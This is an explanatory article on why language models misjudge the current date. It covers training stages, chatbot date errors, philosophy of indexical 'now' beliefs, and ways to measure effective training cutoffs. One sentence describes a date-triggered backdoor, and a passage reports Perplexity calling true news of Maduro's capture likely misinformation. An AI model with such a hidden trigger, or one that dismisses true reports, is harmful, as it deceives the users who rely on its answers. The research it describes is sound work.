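# How language models represent the present date, and why they get it wrong

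## Why would a language model not know what day it is?

A language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model learns from a very large body of text that ends at some date, and people use the model for months or years afterwards. Nothing in the finished program records how much later it is now. A chatbot may therefore name the wrong year, repeat a rule that has since changed, or say that something in last week's news didn't happen. These are failures of temporal self-location, which means working out the current date, how much time has passed, and which events have already happened.

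### The stages of a model's life

In pre-training, the first stage of development, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. What the model learns about the world at this stage is stored in the weights. The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, no text entered the training data. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is, describes the cutoff as a strict boundary beyond which a model cannot give accurate information without consulting an outside source.

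Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters, or other AI models, prefer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the year a model names when asked what year it is comes from post-training, while the year implied by its verb tenses comes from pre-training.

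The developer then releases the model for people to use and seldom retrains it. Pęzik and colleagues explain that retraining a large model is often impractical and can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called "catastrophic forgetting". More recent knowledge usually comes with the next model.

During use, four more terms matter:

- The context is all the text that goes into the model when it produces an answer, including the user's message and the conversation so far.
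- The system prompt is text that the developer or operator places in the context before the user's first message. Users normally do not see it.
- Tools are programs outside the model, such as a search engine, a calendar or a clock. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the context.
- Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by search, and adding them to the context.

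The US company Anthropic lists two cutoffs for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Choosing a model*. The training data ran to July 2025, but the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025, and may stop earlier on a particular topic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, places post-training after pre-training without dating it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives the release date, and its *Model deprecations* gives the end-of-life dates.

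| Date | Stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Months since the end of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | Reliable knowledge ends | −6 |
| July 2025 | Training data ends | 0 |
| Before 29 September 2025 | Post-training finishes (no published date) | under 2 |
| 29 September 2025 | Release | 2 |
| 15 January 2026 | In use: the model gets the question "is 2027 next year?" | 5½ |
| 30 September 2026 | Deprecation: the model still works, but Anthropic advises customers to move to another | 14 |
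| 30 November 2026 | Date set for retirement, after which requests fail | 16 |

The model's reliable knowledge was therefore already eight months old on the day of its release. Some models stay in service much longer after their training data ends. Claude Haiku 3's training data stopped in August 2023, and Anthropic retired the model on 20 April 2026, more than two and a half years later. Newer models are trained on later text (up to June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1), but they go through the same stages. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes pre-training followed by post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

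### The weights stay the same

A language model's weights do not change while it is in use. Anthropic promotes this as a benefit. Each of its model names carries a snapshot date, and models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform, so developers can rely on stable behaviour.

Suppose a developer sends Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the words "What year is it?" on 30 September 2025, and again fourteen months later. The weights and context are the same both times, so the model assigns the same probabilities to the possible answers. The replies may still differ, because the software usually picks among likely words partly at random, but that difference carries no information about the date.

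A model must therefore get the date from its context or infer it. It might notice that its training text seems to thin out in 2025. Since companies release models some months after the text ends, and people use them for a year or more, it could infer that the present year is probably 2026. This estimate is sensible, but it doesn't change as time passes while the model is in use.

In its own apps, Anthropic supplies the date through the context. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompt in Anthropic's *System prompts* has a placeholder for the current date, which software fills in at the start of each conversation. The prompt gives the end of January 2025 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the current date, and to use web search for anything after the cutoff. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus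 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* does the same with a cutoff of January 2026.

These prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to send text straight to the model. There the developer has to supply the date, and if they forget, the model can only infer it. Even for the apps, outsiders can read only some of the prompts. According to a later edition of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use other, unpublished versions.

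### Four questions about time

Someone who asks whether a model knows what day it is may have any of these questions in mind:

- What is the date? A user asks an assistant to book a table for next Friday.
- How much time has passed since some event? A user took a painkiller at the start of the conversation and asks whether it is too soon for another.
- Which learned facts still hold? A user asks who the president is.
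- Is a described event past or future? A user asks about the 2026 football World Cup, which the training text of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could describe only as still to come.

A model can get one of these right and another wrong because they require different information. A line in the system prompt gives the model the date, but working out how long ago the user took the painkiller requires both the current time and a record of when the message arrived. The date line isn't enough for this, because a conversation can stay open for hours or days after the software fills in the date.

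Knowing the date also does little to show which facts still hold. A model given today's date can calculate that something it learned from 2024 text is two years old, but the date doesn't show whether that fact has changed. The boiling point of water will be the same, while an office may have a new holder. The date is enough to place a scheduled event, such as the World Cup, in the past or future. It doesn't help with an earthquake or a military raid, which the model can learn about only from a document or a person. Even a reader who doesn't know the date can tell from a match report with a final score that the match is over.

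### "Is 2027 next year?"

In January 2026, several chatbots gave the wrong answer to the question "is 2027 next year?" Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results, answered "no". Mint, an Indian newspaper, repeated the search with slightly different wording and got "No, 2026 is next year. The current year is 2025". The reasoning in that reply is sound, but it starts from the wrong year.

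The news site Futurism (2026) got a different answer from the same product. This answer correctly gave the current year as 2026, but its reasoning was wrong. It placed 2027 two years away, with 2028 as next year and 2027 as the year after that.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the date. Its reply to Futurism opened with "No, 2027 is not next year", then gave the current date as Thursday, January 15, 2026, and concluded in the same sentence that next year would be 2027. It then corrected the contradiction. The free version of ChatGPT 5.2 made the same mistake and corrected it too. Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly, and Mint found no such error in Google's AI Mode, which used Gemini 3.

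Claude's full date, including the weekday, almost certainly came from the context, because weights fixed in 2025 cannot contain it. The answer may still have begun with "No" because 2027 was hardly ever next year in the training text. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the context for the next. The "No" came before the date in the reply, and only the text after the date could build on it. This explanation is plausible, but a handful of transcripts cannot establish it.

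Checking whether an answer's conclusion follows from the year it states distinguishes the two faults. The 2025 answer's conclusion does follow, so the system had the wrong date, and putting the correct date in the context might have fixed the answer. Claude's first answer stated the correct year but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it, so supplying the date again would not help. The evidence is limited to screenshots and single trials, and a model may answer differently on the next attempt, but it is enough to show that both faults occur and that AI Overview was capable of either.

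In an earlier, similar case, Android Authority (2025) reported in May 2025 that Google's AI Overview, when asked whether it was 2025, replied that it was 2024. The user who first noticed the error got a reply with the correct day and month. A model's weights cannot supply the current day of the month, so the system had probably received some information about the present date and still got the year wrong. Android Authority found that Google Search was giving the correct year two days later.

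### What depends on it

A *de nunc* belief is a belief about the present, held as being about now and not merely about some date. "The meeting is starting now" expresses one, but "the meeting starts at noon on 15 January" does not. A person can believe the second all day without getting up to go, so beliefs about dates cannot replace beliefs about now. For a chatbot, "belief" can simply mean an assumption reflected in its answers.

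A wrong belief about the date does the most obvious damage in scheduling. An assistant that is a year behind puts an appointment for 15 January on the wrong weekday, because that date fell on a Wednesday in 2025 and a Thursday in 2026. It may also treat a deadline that has passed as still a year away.

Outdated advice is harder to spot, because the user may not realise that the answer depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for action. The European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024. The model, whose cutoff the researchers' own benchmark suggests was probably October 2023, relied on older American standards that allow more lead. Part of the error was geographical, because American standards do not apply to European factories. But the answer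 also included no warning that limits might have changed since the model was trained.

van Adrichem and colleagues list two further harms. A model that misjudges its own cutoff may refuse questions that it could have answered. And an attacker may be able to train a model to behave normally until the context indicates a certain year, and then to switch to some hidden behaviour.

Chatbots' denials of real events have drawn the most public attention. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid within hours, and ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". *Wired* attributed the answer to the model's cutoff of September 2024 and called it expected behaviour. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism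 asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

Probably nobody retrained the model in those two days. The Tow Center concludes that inconsistent decisions about when to search caused the error, and that failing to search on a question about the news is a product defect for a company that advertises live search. That seems right about the product, though the cutoff still explains why the model answered wrongly when it didn't search. Perplexity, an AI search service, did more than deny the capture. Its answer to *Wired* suggested that any claims of Maduro's capture the user had seen probably came from misinformation. CJR warns that answers like this may convince people who have read accurate news that they have been deceived.

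## Why is knowing every date not enough to know that it is now?

A calendar lists every date of the year but does not mark which one is today. Someone could memorize it and still not know whether it was time to leave for a meeting. John Perry posed this as a philosophical problem in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon the professor is sitting motionless in his office, then suddenly begins to move because he has come to believe, as he would put it, that the meeting starts now.

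### The professor and the noon meeting

The professor believed all along that the meeting starts at noon, so that belief cannot explain why he got up when he did. A colleague might still explain his departure by saying "he believes the meeting starts at noon", but this works only because the listener assumes the professor also believes it is now noon. If he had thought it was five in the afternoon, his belief about when the meeting starts would not explain why he left.

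The argument has five steps. It uses "proposition" for something that is simply true or false, no matter who considers it or when.

1. Before he moves and as he moves, the professor believes the same dated proposition: the meeting starts at noon on that day.
2. He wants the same thing throughout, which is to be on time.
3. He sits still before and gets up after.
4. A change in his beliefs must explain the change in what he does.
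5. His beliefs have therefore changed in some way that the dated proposition leaves out.

The *Self-Locating Beliefs* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) calls this kind of reasoning an argument from difference. The professor gains a *de nunc* belief. The word "now" in his explanation is an indexical, like "I", "here" and "today". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* defines an indexical as an expression whose content varies from one context of use to another. Perry calls an indexical essential when replacing it with another term for the same thing destroys the explanation.

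Perry argues that learning another dated proposition, such as that noon is when the bell in the corridor rings, explains the professor's action only if he also believes that the time described is now. The professor may not even have such a description in mind. A person can believe that it is now time to rake the leaves without having a concept that fits only that moment.

Another possible solution is to allow propositions that are true at some times and false at others. "Elizabeth is Queen of England" was true in 1960 but not in 1940. On this view, "My meeting starts now" is true for the professor at noon but false an hour earlier, and he gets up because he comes to believe it. Perry replies with a variation on the story, in which the professor studies indexicals and has written "My meeting starts now" on his blackboard. For hours he has believed that this sentence is true for him at noon.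 He still believes this when noon arrives, but it gives him no reason to get up unless he also believes that it is now noon.

Perry concludes that what a person believes is different from the belief state he is in when he believes it. Professors who have said "The department meeting is starting now" had different meetings and times in mind, so they did not all believe the same thing. But they were all in the same belief state, which helps predict their behaviour. Those just down the hall go to the meeting, those across campus curse and feel guilty, and those on leave smile.

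One professor can also believe the same thing about noon while in different belief states. In the morning he thinks that the meeting will begin, at noon that it is beginning, and later that it has begun. Perry lists the actions that suit these states as "preparation, movement, apology".

### Relief that something is over

Feelings also depend on *de nunc* belief. In *Thank Goodness that's Over* (1959), the logician Arthur Prior argued that people who say those words after something unpleasant are glad that it is over, not that it ended on, say, 15 June 1954. A patient may know the date of an operation weeks ahead and feel no relief until it is over.

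Comparing the event with the moment of speaking doesn't help either. Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, points out that if the event ends earlier than a certain remark, this is just as true before the event as after it. So this fact cannot be what the patient is suddenly glad about.

Prior drew controversial conclusions from this about the nature of time. Some philosophers hold that being present is a basic property that one time has and all others lack. Prosser rejects that view and notes that other indexicals, such as "here", behave much the same way. It makes sense to be thankful that a tiger is not here, but not, without further information, that it is not at the location of some particular utterance. Few people would infer from this that "here" names a special property of one place. Prior's case is therefore better evidence about how people think of the present than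 about the present itself.

### Character and content

The philosopher David Kaplan's theory of indexicals helps to describe what changes in the professor. Kaplan's *On the Logic of Demonstratives* distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The content of a sentence is what someone says by using it on a particular occasion. Its character stays the same from one occasion to the next. Character is a rule, or mathematically a function, that takes a context (a speaker, a time, a place and the circumstances) and gives a content.

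Kaplan's example is "I was insulted yesterday". When he said this on 21 April 1973, the content was roughly that David Kaplan is insulted on 20 April 1973. If someone else had said it, or he had said it on another day, the content would have been different but the character would have been the same.

In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) applies the theory to a new version of his old case. Jane is in her office shortly before noon on a Wednesday and has a committee meeting down the hall at noon. Her office-mate Fred asks when it starts, and she says that it starts at noon. Then she looks at her watch, sees that noon is seconds away, and dashes off, telling Fred that the meeting starts now. The table compares her two sentences and shows what each would have meant at three o'clock.

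| Sentence | Character | Content at noon on Wednesday | Content at 3 p.m. on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting starts at noon" | The meeting starts at 12 p.m. on the day of speaking | The meeting starts at 12 p.m. on Wednesday | The meeting starts at 12 p.m. on Wednesday |
| "The meeting starts now" | The meeting starts at the time of speaking | The meeting starts at 12 p.m. on Wednesday | The meeting starts at 3 p.m. on Wednesday |

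At noon the sentences have the same content but different characters. Similarly, what the professor believes about the meeting stays the same, while the way he believes it changes. Perry's belief states correspond roughly to characters, and he acknowledges taking the idea from Kaplan. The rule for "now" is simplest when the listener hears the words as the speaker says them, which does not happen with a recorded message.

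### Locating oneself in time

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) proposed that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Many philosophers, including Lewis until then, had treated a proposition as a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. On that view, someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone takes herself to live in one of the worlds where it does. Living in such a world is one property she can ascribe to herself. But people also live at different places and times within a world, so she can also ascribe to herself the property of living at a time when a certain meeting is starting.

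Philosophers often restate this in terms of centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world *w* with one individual *i* and one time *t* marked in it, or ⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩ for short. The professor's beliefs then look like this:

- "The meeting starts at noon on Wednesday" is the set of all ⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩ in which the meeting in *w* starts at noon on Wednesday. The condition concerns only *w*, so *t* could be any time at all.
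- "The meeting starts now" is the set of all ⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩ in which the meeting in *w* starts at *t*.

Someone who holds both beliefs has ruled out every centred world except those in which *t* is noon on Wednesday, so they know what time it is. A person who is unsure can divide their confidence among several values of *t*.

Lewis argued for his view with a story about two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They have no true propositions left to learn, so the knowledge they lack must be of another kind. Ball remarks in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that the case is easy to duplicate. In a version about time, a woman could know the complete history of the world, including everything she does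 on every morning of her life, and still wake in a dark room not knowing which of those mornings it is.

Lewis borrowed a more ordinary example from Perry, in which an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library. He learns more and more about the world, but none of the books shows where he is. According to Lewis, he could still find out, but he would need to combine his reading with what he sees around him. The reading may convince him that exactly one person in the world is in that situation, namely Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor. In the same way, a person who has read that the bell rings at noon can learn that it is noon by hearing the bell.

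Lewis and Perry agree about the problem but describe the solution differently. Suppose two professors at different universities both think "my meeting is starting now", and only one is right. Lewis would say they believe the same thing, which is true of one professor and false of the other. Perry would say they are in the same belief state but believe different things, one true and one false.

Lewis can also answer the blackboard story, because thinking that a sentence is true at noon is not the same as ascribing to oneself the property of being at the start of a meeting. This answer relies heavily on the notion of "ascribing to oneself". Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that Lewis's explanation depends entirely on this notion, which he leaves unexplained.

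### Is there anything special about "now"?

Cappelen and Dever claim more broadly that indexicals have no "interesting or distinctive" role in explaining action. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, illustrates this with two ancient names for the planet Venus, Hesperus and Phosphorus. Someone wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to send one to Phosphorus, but does nothing because she doesn't realise that they are the same planet. The example contains no "I" or "now", and nobody would conclude from it that human action depends on a special kind of Hesperus-thought. On the sceptics' view, the professor likewise fails to act because he hasn't realised that "noon" and "now" refer to the same time.

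This is a good objection to the five-step argument, because the same steps apply to the missile case with a planet in place of a time. The argument shows that people's behaviour depends on how they think of a thing as well as on which thing it is, but this is true of planets as well as times.

The cases still differ. The woman with the missile can act once she learns that the two names refer to one planet, though she also needs to know when to press the button. The professor could learn that noon is when the bell rings, the canteen opens and the post arrives, but he would stay in his chair until he learned that one of these things was happening now. "Now" seems to come up in every case and "Hesperus" only in some, but a few stories are not enough to prove this.

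Perry replied in 2022 that his critics had misread him, and that he had claimed only that "now" is essential for conveying certain information. If Jane says that the meeting starts at noon, Fred can infer that she will leave some time that day. But if she says that it starts now, he can infer that she will leave at once, which no other expression for the same time would have told him.

Perry denies claiming that Jane needs a word like "now" in her mind to get up. Perception already gives an animal information about what is happening around it at the time. A man who sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer learns that there is a beer in front of him and reaches for it. The same movement works for anyone with arms in the same situation, whatever the date. This reply defends Perry's claim about explanation, but it leaves open whether a person can act without any thought about the present.

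Prosser defends a stronger claim, though he agrees with the sceptics that indexicals as such are not what matters and that they do not need a special kind of content. He argues that the thinker's relation to a time or place matters because it determines what the thinker can do there. Someone may think "it rains constantly there" about a distant town, travel to the town, think "it rains constantly here", and open an umbrella. The traveller's belief about rain has not changed, but the traveller has gained a belief about being in the town.

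Knowing the facts about such relations is not enough, because Lewis's gods know all of them. Prosser argues that a person must know the relation in a way that only someone who stands in it can. He claims that many common human actions require this knowledge, but leaves open whether all possible actions do.

### Does every action need a thought about now?

Morgan goes further and claims that every intentional action requires *de nunc* thought. He also claims that action does not require *de se* thought, which is thought about oneself that one understands to be about oneself. Both sides in the debate had assumed that action requires either both kinds of thought or neither.

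Morgan uses an example from the philosopher Ofra Magidor to argue that people can act without *de se* thought. Ofra intends the charity Oxfam to receive a donation, and she fishes in her pocket for a banknote. Her intention is about Oxfam, not herself. Her body carries out the movements without any further intention, just as people reach into a pocket without planning how their shoulder blades will move. Cappelen and Dever have a similar case in which Herman saves a child called Nora while thinking only about her. The philosopher Peter Ludlow objected that Herman's belief that Nora is in danger must be a belief that she is in danger now. If Ludlow is right, the example supports half of Morgan's view, because Herman cannot leave the present out of his thoughts even if he can leave himself out.

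Morgan's own argument starts from two questions about any intentional action. Why did this person do it when others did not? And why did they do it then, rather than a few minutes earlier or later? He holds that both always have an answer in the person's state of mind, even one as shallow as "they wanted to".

Ofra's intention can settle the question about the person without mentioning her, because the intention is hers and a person's intentions can lead only to that person's actions. Morgan tests this with a science-fiction case in which he takes control of someone else's unconscious body and uses it to shoot the President. Morgan is still the one who acts in this case.

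The question about timing is harder to answer in this way, because intentions last. Morgan imagines doing a physiotherapy exercise at 12.03 and considers which intention could explain the time:

- At 12.03 he intends to do the exercise at some time or other. This doesn't explain why he does it at 12.03, since he could have the same intention all day.
- At 12.03 he intends to do it at 12.03. This explains the timing only if he also knows that it is 12.03.
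- At 12.03 he intends to do it now. This explains the timing without any further assumption.

He concludes that only a *de nunc* intention is enough. The reason is that a person exists at many times and must choose when to act, but is only one person and so has no similar choice about who will act.

An opponent could reply that people choose who will act whenever they delegate. Ofra could have asked Herman to make the donation. Morgan answers that Ofra would still have acted, by asking, and that Herman would then have acted on his own intention. Putting something off is different, because if Morgan decides at nine o'clock to exercise at eleven, he performs no action at nine. Morgan says Ofra could have reached into her pocket instead of asking Herman just because she is wired that way.

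This last answer creates a problem for the rest of his argument. If wiring can settle how Ofra carries out her intention, it is not obvious why it couldn't also settle when she does. Suppose a man intends to exercise at some point today, and some process below the level of thought starts him at 12.03. Morgan would have to say either that this is not an intentional action or that the man had a thought about the present as he began. The second option is plausible if something as simple as seeing a ball coming and catching it counts as such a thought. But then Morgan's conclusion is less demanding than it sounds, and is close to Perry's view that perception supplies the present without an inner "now".

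The argument is more convincing for plans with a set time. Someone who plans to exercise at 12.03 but doesn't know when it is 12.03 can succeed only by luck or with help, such as an alarm. The alarm goes off on time without believing anything, so good timing alone is not evidence of *de nunc* thought.

### Keeping a belief as time passes

*De nunc* beliefs also have to be updated as time passes. The German logician Gottlob Frege observed that a person who thinks "today is a beautiful day" on Monday can express the same thought on Tuesday with "yesterday was a beautiful day". Repeating the original words on Tuesday would express a belief about Tuesday. Kaplan asked what it means to say that someone who once asserted a sentence with an indexical has or has not changed his mind. In an example from the philosopher Jérôme Dokic, someone says on Monday that today is a beautiful day and on Tuesday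 that today is an awful day. The speaker may still believe that Monday was beautiful, even though the two remarks sound opposed.

Prosser (2005), in *Cognitive Dynamics and Indexicals*, suggests that a belief of this kind involves two ways of thinking about the day. One picks out the day and can stay the same. The other concerns the thinker's relation to the day and changes when "today" becomes "yesterday". Most people make this change without noticing, but they need to know roughly how much time has passed to make it.

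In Washington Irving's story, Rip Van Winkle falls asleep for twenty years and wakes up thinking it is the next day. Perry used him in 1979 to show what happens when a person's belief states stay the same while the context changes. Rip still believes he is a young man, which was true when he fell asleep but became false without any change in his mind.

Suppose Rip thought "today is a nice day" just before he fell asleep. When he wakes, he thinks "yesterday was a nice day". But his "yesterday" refers to the day before he woke, which he slept through and may have been rainy. Philosophers disagree about whether he still has his original belief.

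Kaplan saw a problem for Frege here. If keeping the belief means replacing "today" with "yesterday", Rip has lost it, because his new sentence is about the wrong day. Kaplan found this strange, since Rip does seem to remember the original day. Bozickovic (2005) says in *Do Characters Play a Cognitive Role?* that Kaplan offers no solution.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans accepted that Rip has lost the belief. Evans compared Rip to a man who loses track of an object and can no longer keep his original beliefs about it. On this view, Rip only thinks he has kept his belief, because keeping a belief about a day requires keeping track of time.

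In *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters* (1997), Perry argues that Evans is wrong about Rip and that it is "remarkably easy" to retain a belief. Rip's attempt to update his belief fails, but he can still think of the same day as the day he remembers or, if the memory has faded, as the day he acquired this belief.

Bozickovic tests Evans's requirement on a much shorter lapse, using a case from the philosopher João Branquinho. At 11.58 p.m. Jones thinks that today is a nice day. Three minutes later he is unsure whether midnight has passed and has no way to check, so he cannot say whether the nice day is today or yesterday. It would be odd to say that he no longer believes what he believed three minutes earlier. Bozickovic concludes that Evans's requirement is too strict, although he allows that Evans could be right about someone who has been out of touch for twenty years.

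Bozickovic also objects to Perry that Rip has no idea "yesterday" is the wrong word, so it is unclear why Rip would turn to one of the alternatives. Bozickovic thinks a person keeps the belief by remembering the day, whatever words they would choose for it. This fits both cases better than Evans's view does. It also explains how Rip can be right about the weather on a particular day but wrong about how long ago that day was.

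A language model in use long after its training cutoff resembles Rip in some ways. Its weights do not change, but a statement such as "she is the president" can become false. Statements with a date attached remain true, like Rip's memory of the weather. But Rip kept track of time until he fell asleep, and his mistake is to think that one night has passed instead of twenty years. A model cannot lose track of time as Rip did, because it never kept track of it. Its training text comes from many different years, "today" in that text refers to many different days, and the model has no "today" of its own that it should have changed to "yesterday". It is more like Lingens, who has plenty to read but cannot work out from it where he is, except that Lingens can also look around him and a model has only its context.

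## What date does a model assume when nobody tells it?

When its context gives no date, a finished chatbot gives roughly the year of its training cutoff as the current year. But a model's knowledge ends at different times for different subjects, the cutoff it states is often wrong, and some of its answers aren't consistent with any single present date.

Three more terms help to keep these things apart:

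- The effective cutoff is the date to which a model's knowledge of a given source or topic in fact reaches. It is often earlier than the training cutoff that the developer states.
- The self-reported cutoff is the one that the model names when someone asks.
- The assumed present is the date that a model's answers presuppose when nothing in the context gives the date.

### Finding an effective cutoff

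Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the idea of an effective cutoff in *Dated Data* (2024). They imagine a user asking a chatbot for tax advice. The developer states a cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022, and the user can't tell this from the stated date.

Their method relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th one the probability pᵢ, then:

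perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 10 means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is usually lower for text that appeared many times in the model's training data.

Cheng and colleagues used this to date a model's knowledge of Wikipedia:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
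2. They ran the first 512 tokens of every version through the model and measured the perplexity.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Suppose a Wikipedia article on a city names one mayor until 2021 and another afterwards. A model trained mostly on older copies will predict the earlier mayor's name more easily, so the older versions will have lower perplexity. One article is weak evidence, but thousands together can show which period's Wikipedia the model predicts best. Perplexity is often similarly low across a wide range of dates, so the result is a likely period rather than an exact date.

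The method gives the right answer where the answer is known. Three early open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained on the Pile, a collection that contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. Perplexity for all three models drops noticeably around that month.

RedPajama, a later open model, gives a very different result. Its training data includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity is lowest on versions from mid-2019. Someone who relied on the copy's date would think the model's knowledge was nearly four years more recent than it is.

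### Why effective cutoffs are early

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data of several open models for copies of the same articles, and found two causes.

The first is old text in new web crawls. Most developers use Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. A 2023 crawl collects pages that were online in 2023, whenever they were written. Many websites copied Wikipedia articles years ago and never updated them, so a 2023 crawl contains versions going back to 2016.

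The second cause is that the software that developers use to delete repeated text misses many copies that differ only slightly. The researchers found pairs of documents that differed only in their spacing, and others that differed only in their citation numbers. The developers of a model called FalconRW left out every page from Wikipedia's own website, but copies on other sites still got into the training data. The model's perplexity is lowest on versions of Wikipedia pages from around January 2020, although its web text runs to February 2023.

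These causes reinforce each other. An old version of a Wikipedia article may appear in the training data many times, while the version in Wikipedia's official 2023 copy usually appears once. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

A comparison between two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. One was trained on the Pile, which includes three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The second has an earlier effective cutoff because the deliberate repeats no longer outweigh the older copies from the web.

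Newer models show even larger gaps. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data runs to December 2023, and got May 2019. For OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with the same cutoff, they got September 2018. They count these results as errors because they wanted the date when all the training data ends. But Cheng and colleagues defined an effective cutoff for one source at a time, so even if most copies of an encyclopedia in the training data are old, the data may still include last year's news.

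### Testing models on the news

Measuring perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues published in November 2025, needs only the model's answers.

The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, to draft about 8,400 questions from them. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713 (about seven for each week) that nobody could have reliably answered before the news came out. Asking who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 would qualify, but asking the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 would not, because the holiday falls on 5 May every year.

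DeepSeek-V3-0324 also graded every answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. Its grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The researchers then sorted the scores by event date and ran a change-point algorithm, which looks for dates when the average score shifts. Adding more change points always makes the averages fit the scores better, so the algorithm applies a fixed penalty for each one and keeps it only if the improvement exceeds the penalty.

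They also asked each model for its cutoff. The table compares six models' answers with the dates their developers state and the changes the benchmark measured.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None | September 2023 | September 2023, July 2024 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
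| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

All three dates agree only for GPT-4o. Of the 34 models for which the benchmark found a change, about 20 named a cutoff earlier than their last measured change, and nine named a later one.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The last drop is close to Anthropic's stated cutoff. The model's self-reported cutoff is eight months before that drop and does not match the first drop either.

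For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the researchers' main comparison gives only July 2024 as the measured cutoff, ten months after the date the model named. Their fuller results also show a smaller drop in September 2023, the month the model named. The monthly scores on Pęzik and colleagues' online leaderboard show that the model still knew a good deal about the months in between. It scored 0.86 for June 2024, then 0.31 for July and 0 for August. The model may therefore have named the month when its best coverage ended, although a single match could be a coincidence.

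Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop like Claude Sonnet 4's may mark the end of a first round of training, after which the developer added a smaller amount of newer text. This is possible, but twelve of the models in their comparison, from nine companies, have their first drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have finished a round of training in the same month. The drop may instead occur because the questions get harder from that point, or because usable news text on the web became scarcer.

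### When a model refuses to answer

LLMLagBench instructs each model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A low score can therefore mean that the model's training data didn't cover an event, or that post-training taught the model to decline questions about anything after a certain date. LLMLagBench counts refusals separately, but a refusal doesn't show which explanation applies.

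Models differ in how often they refuse. After its last measured change, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B refused 32% and got most of the others wrong. GPT-4o refused 99%, so its three matching dates may partly reflect learned answers about its cutoff.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues found a possible example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). They asked GPT-4o when President Biden met President Xi of China in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt giving the model's cutoff as November 2023 instead of October, it correctly named 15 November and a summit in San Francisco. The model may have guessed, because in October the press was already discussing a possible visit.

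Paleka and colleagues conclude that a stated cutoff is only a guideline. It may cover only pre-training, while post-training can include later text. Grok-3's leaderboard score for December 2024, the month after its stated cutoff, is 1.03, which is too high to explain by guessing.

### Why do models name a date that is too early?

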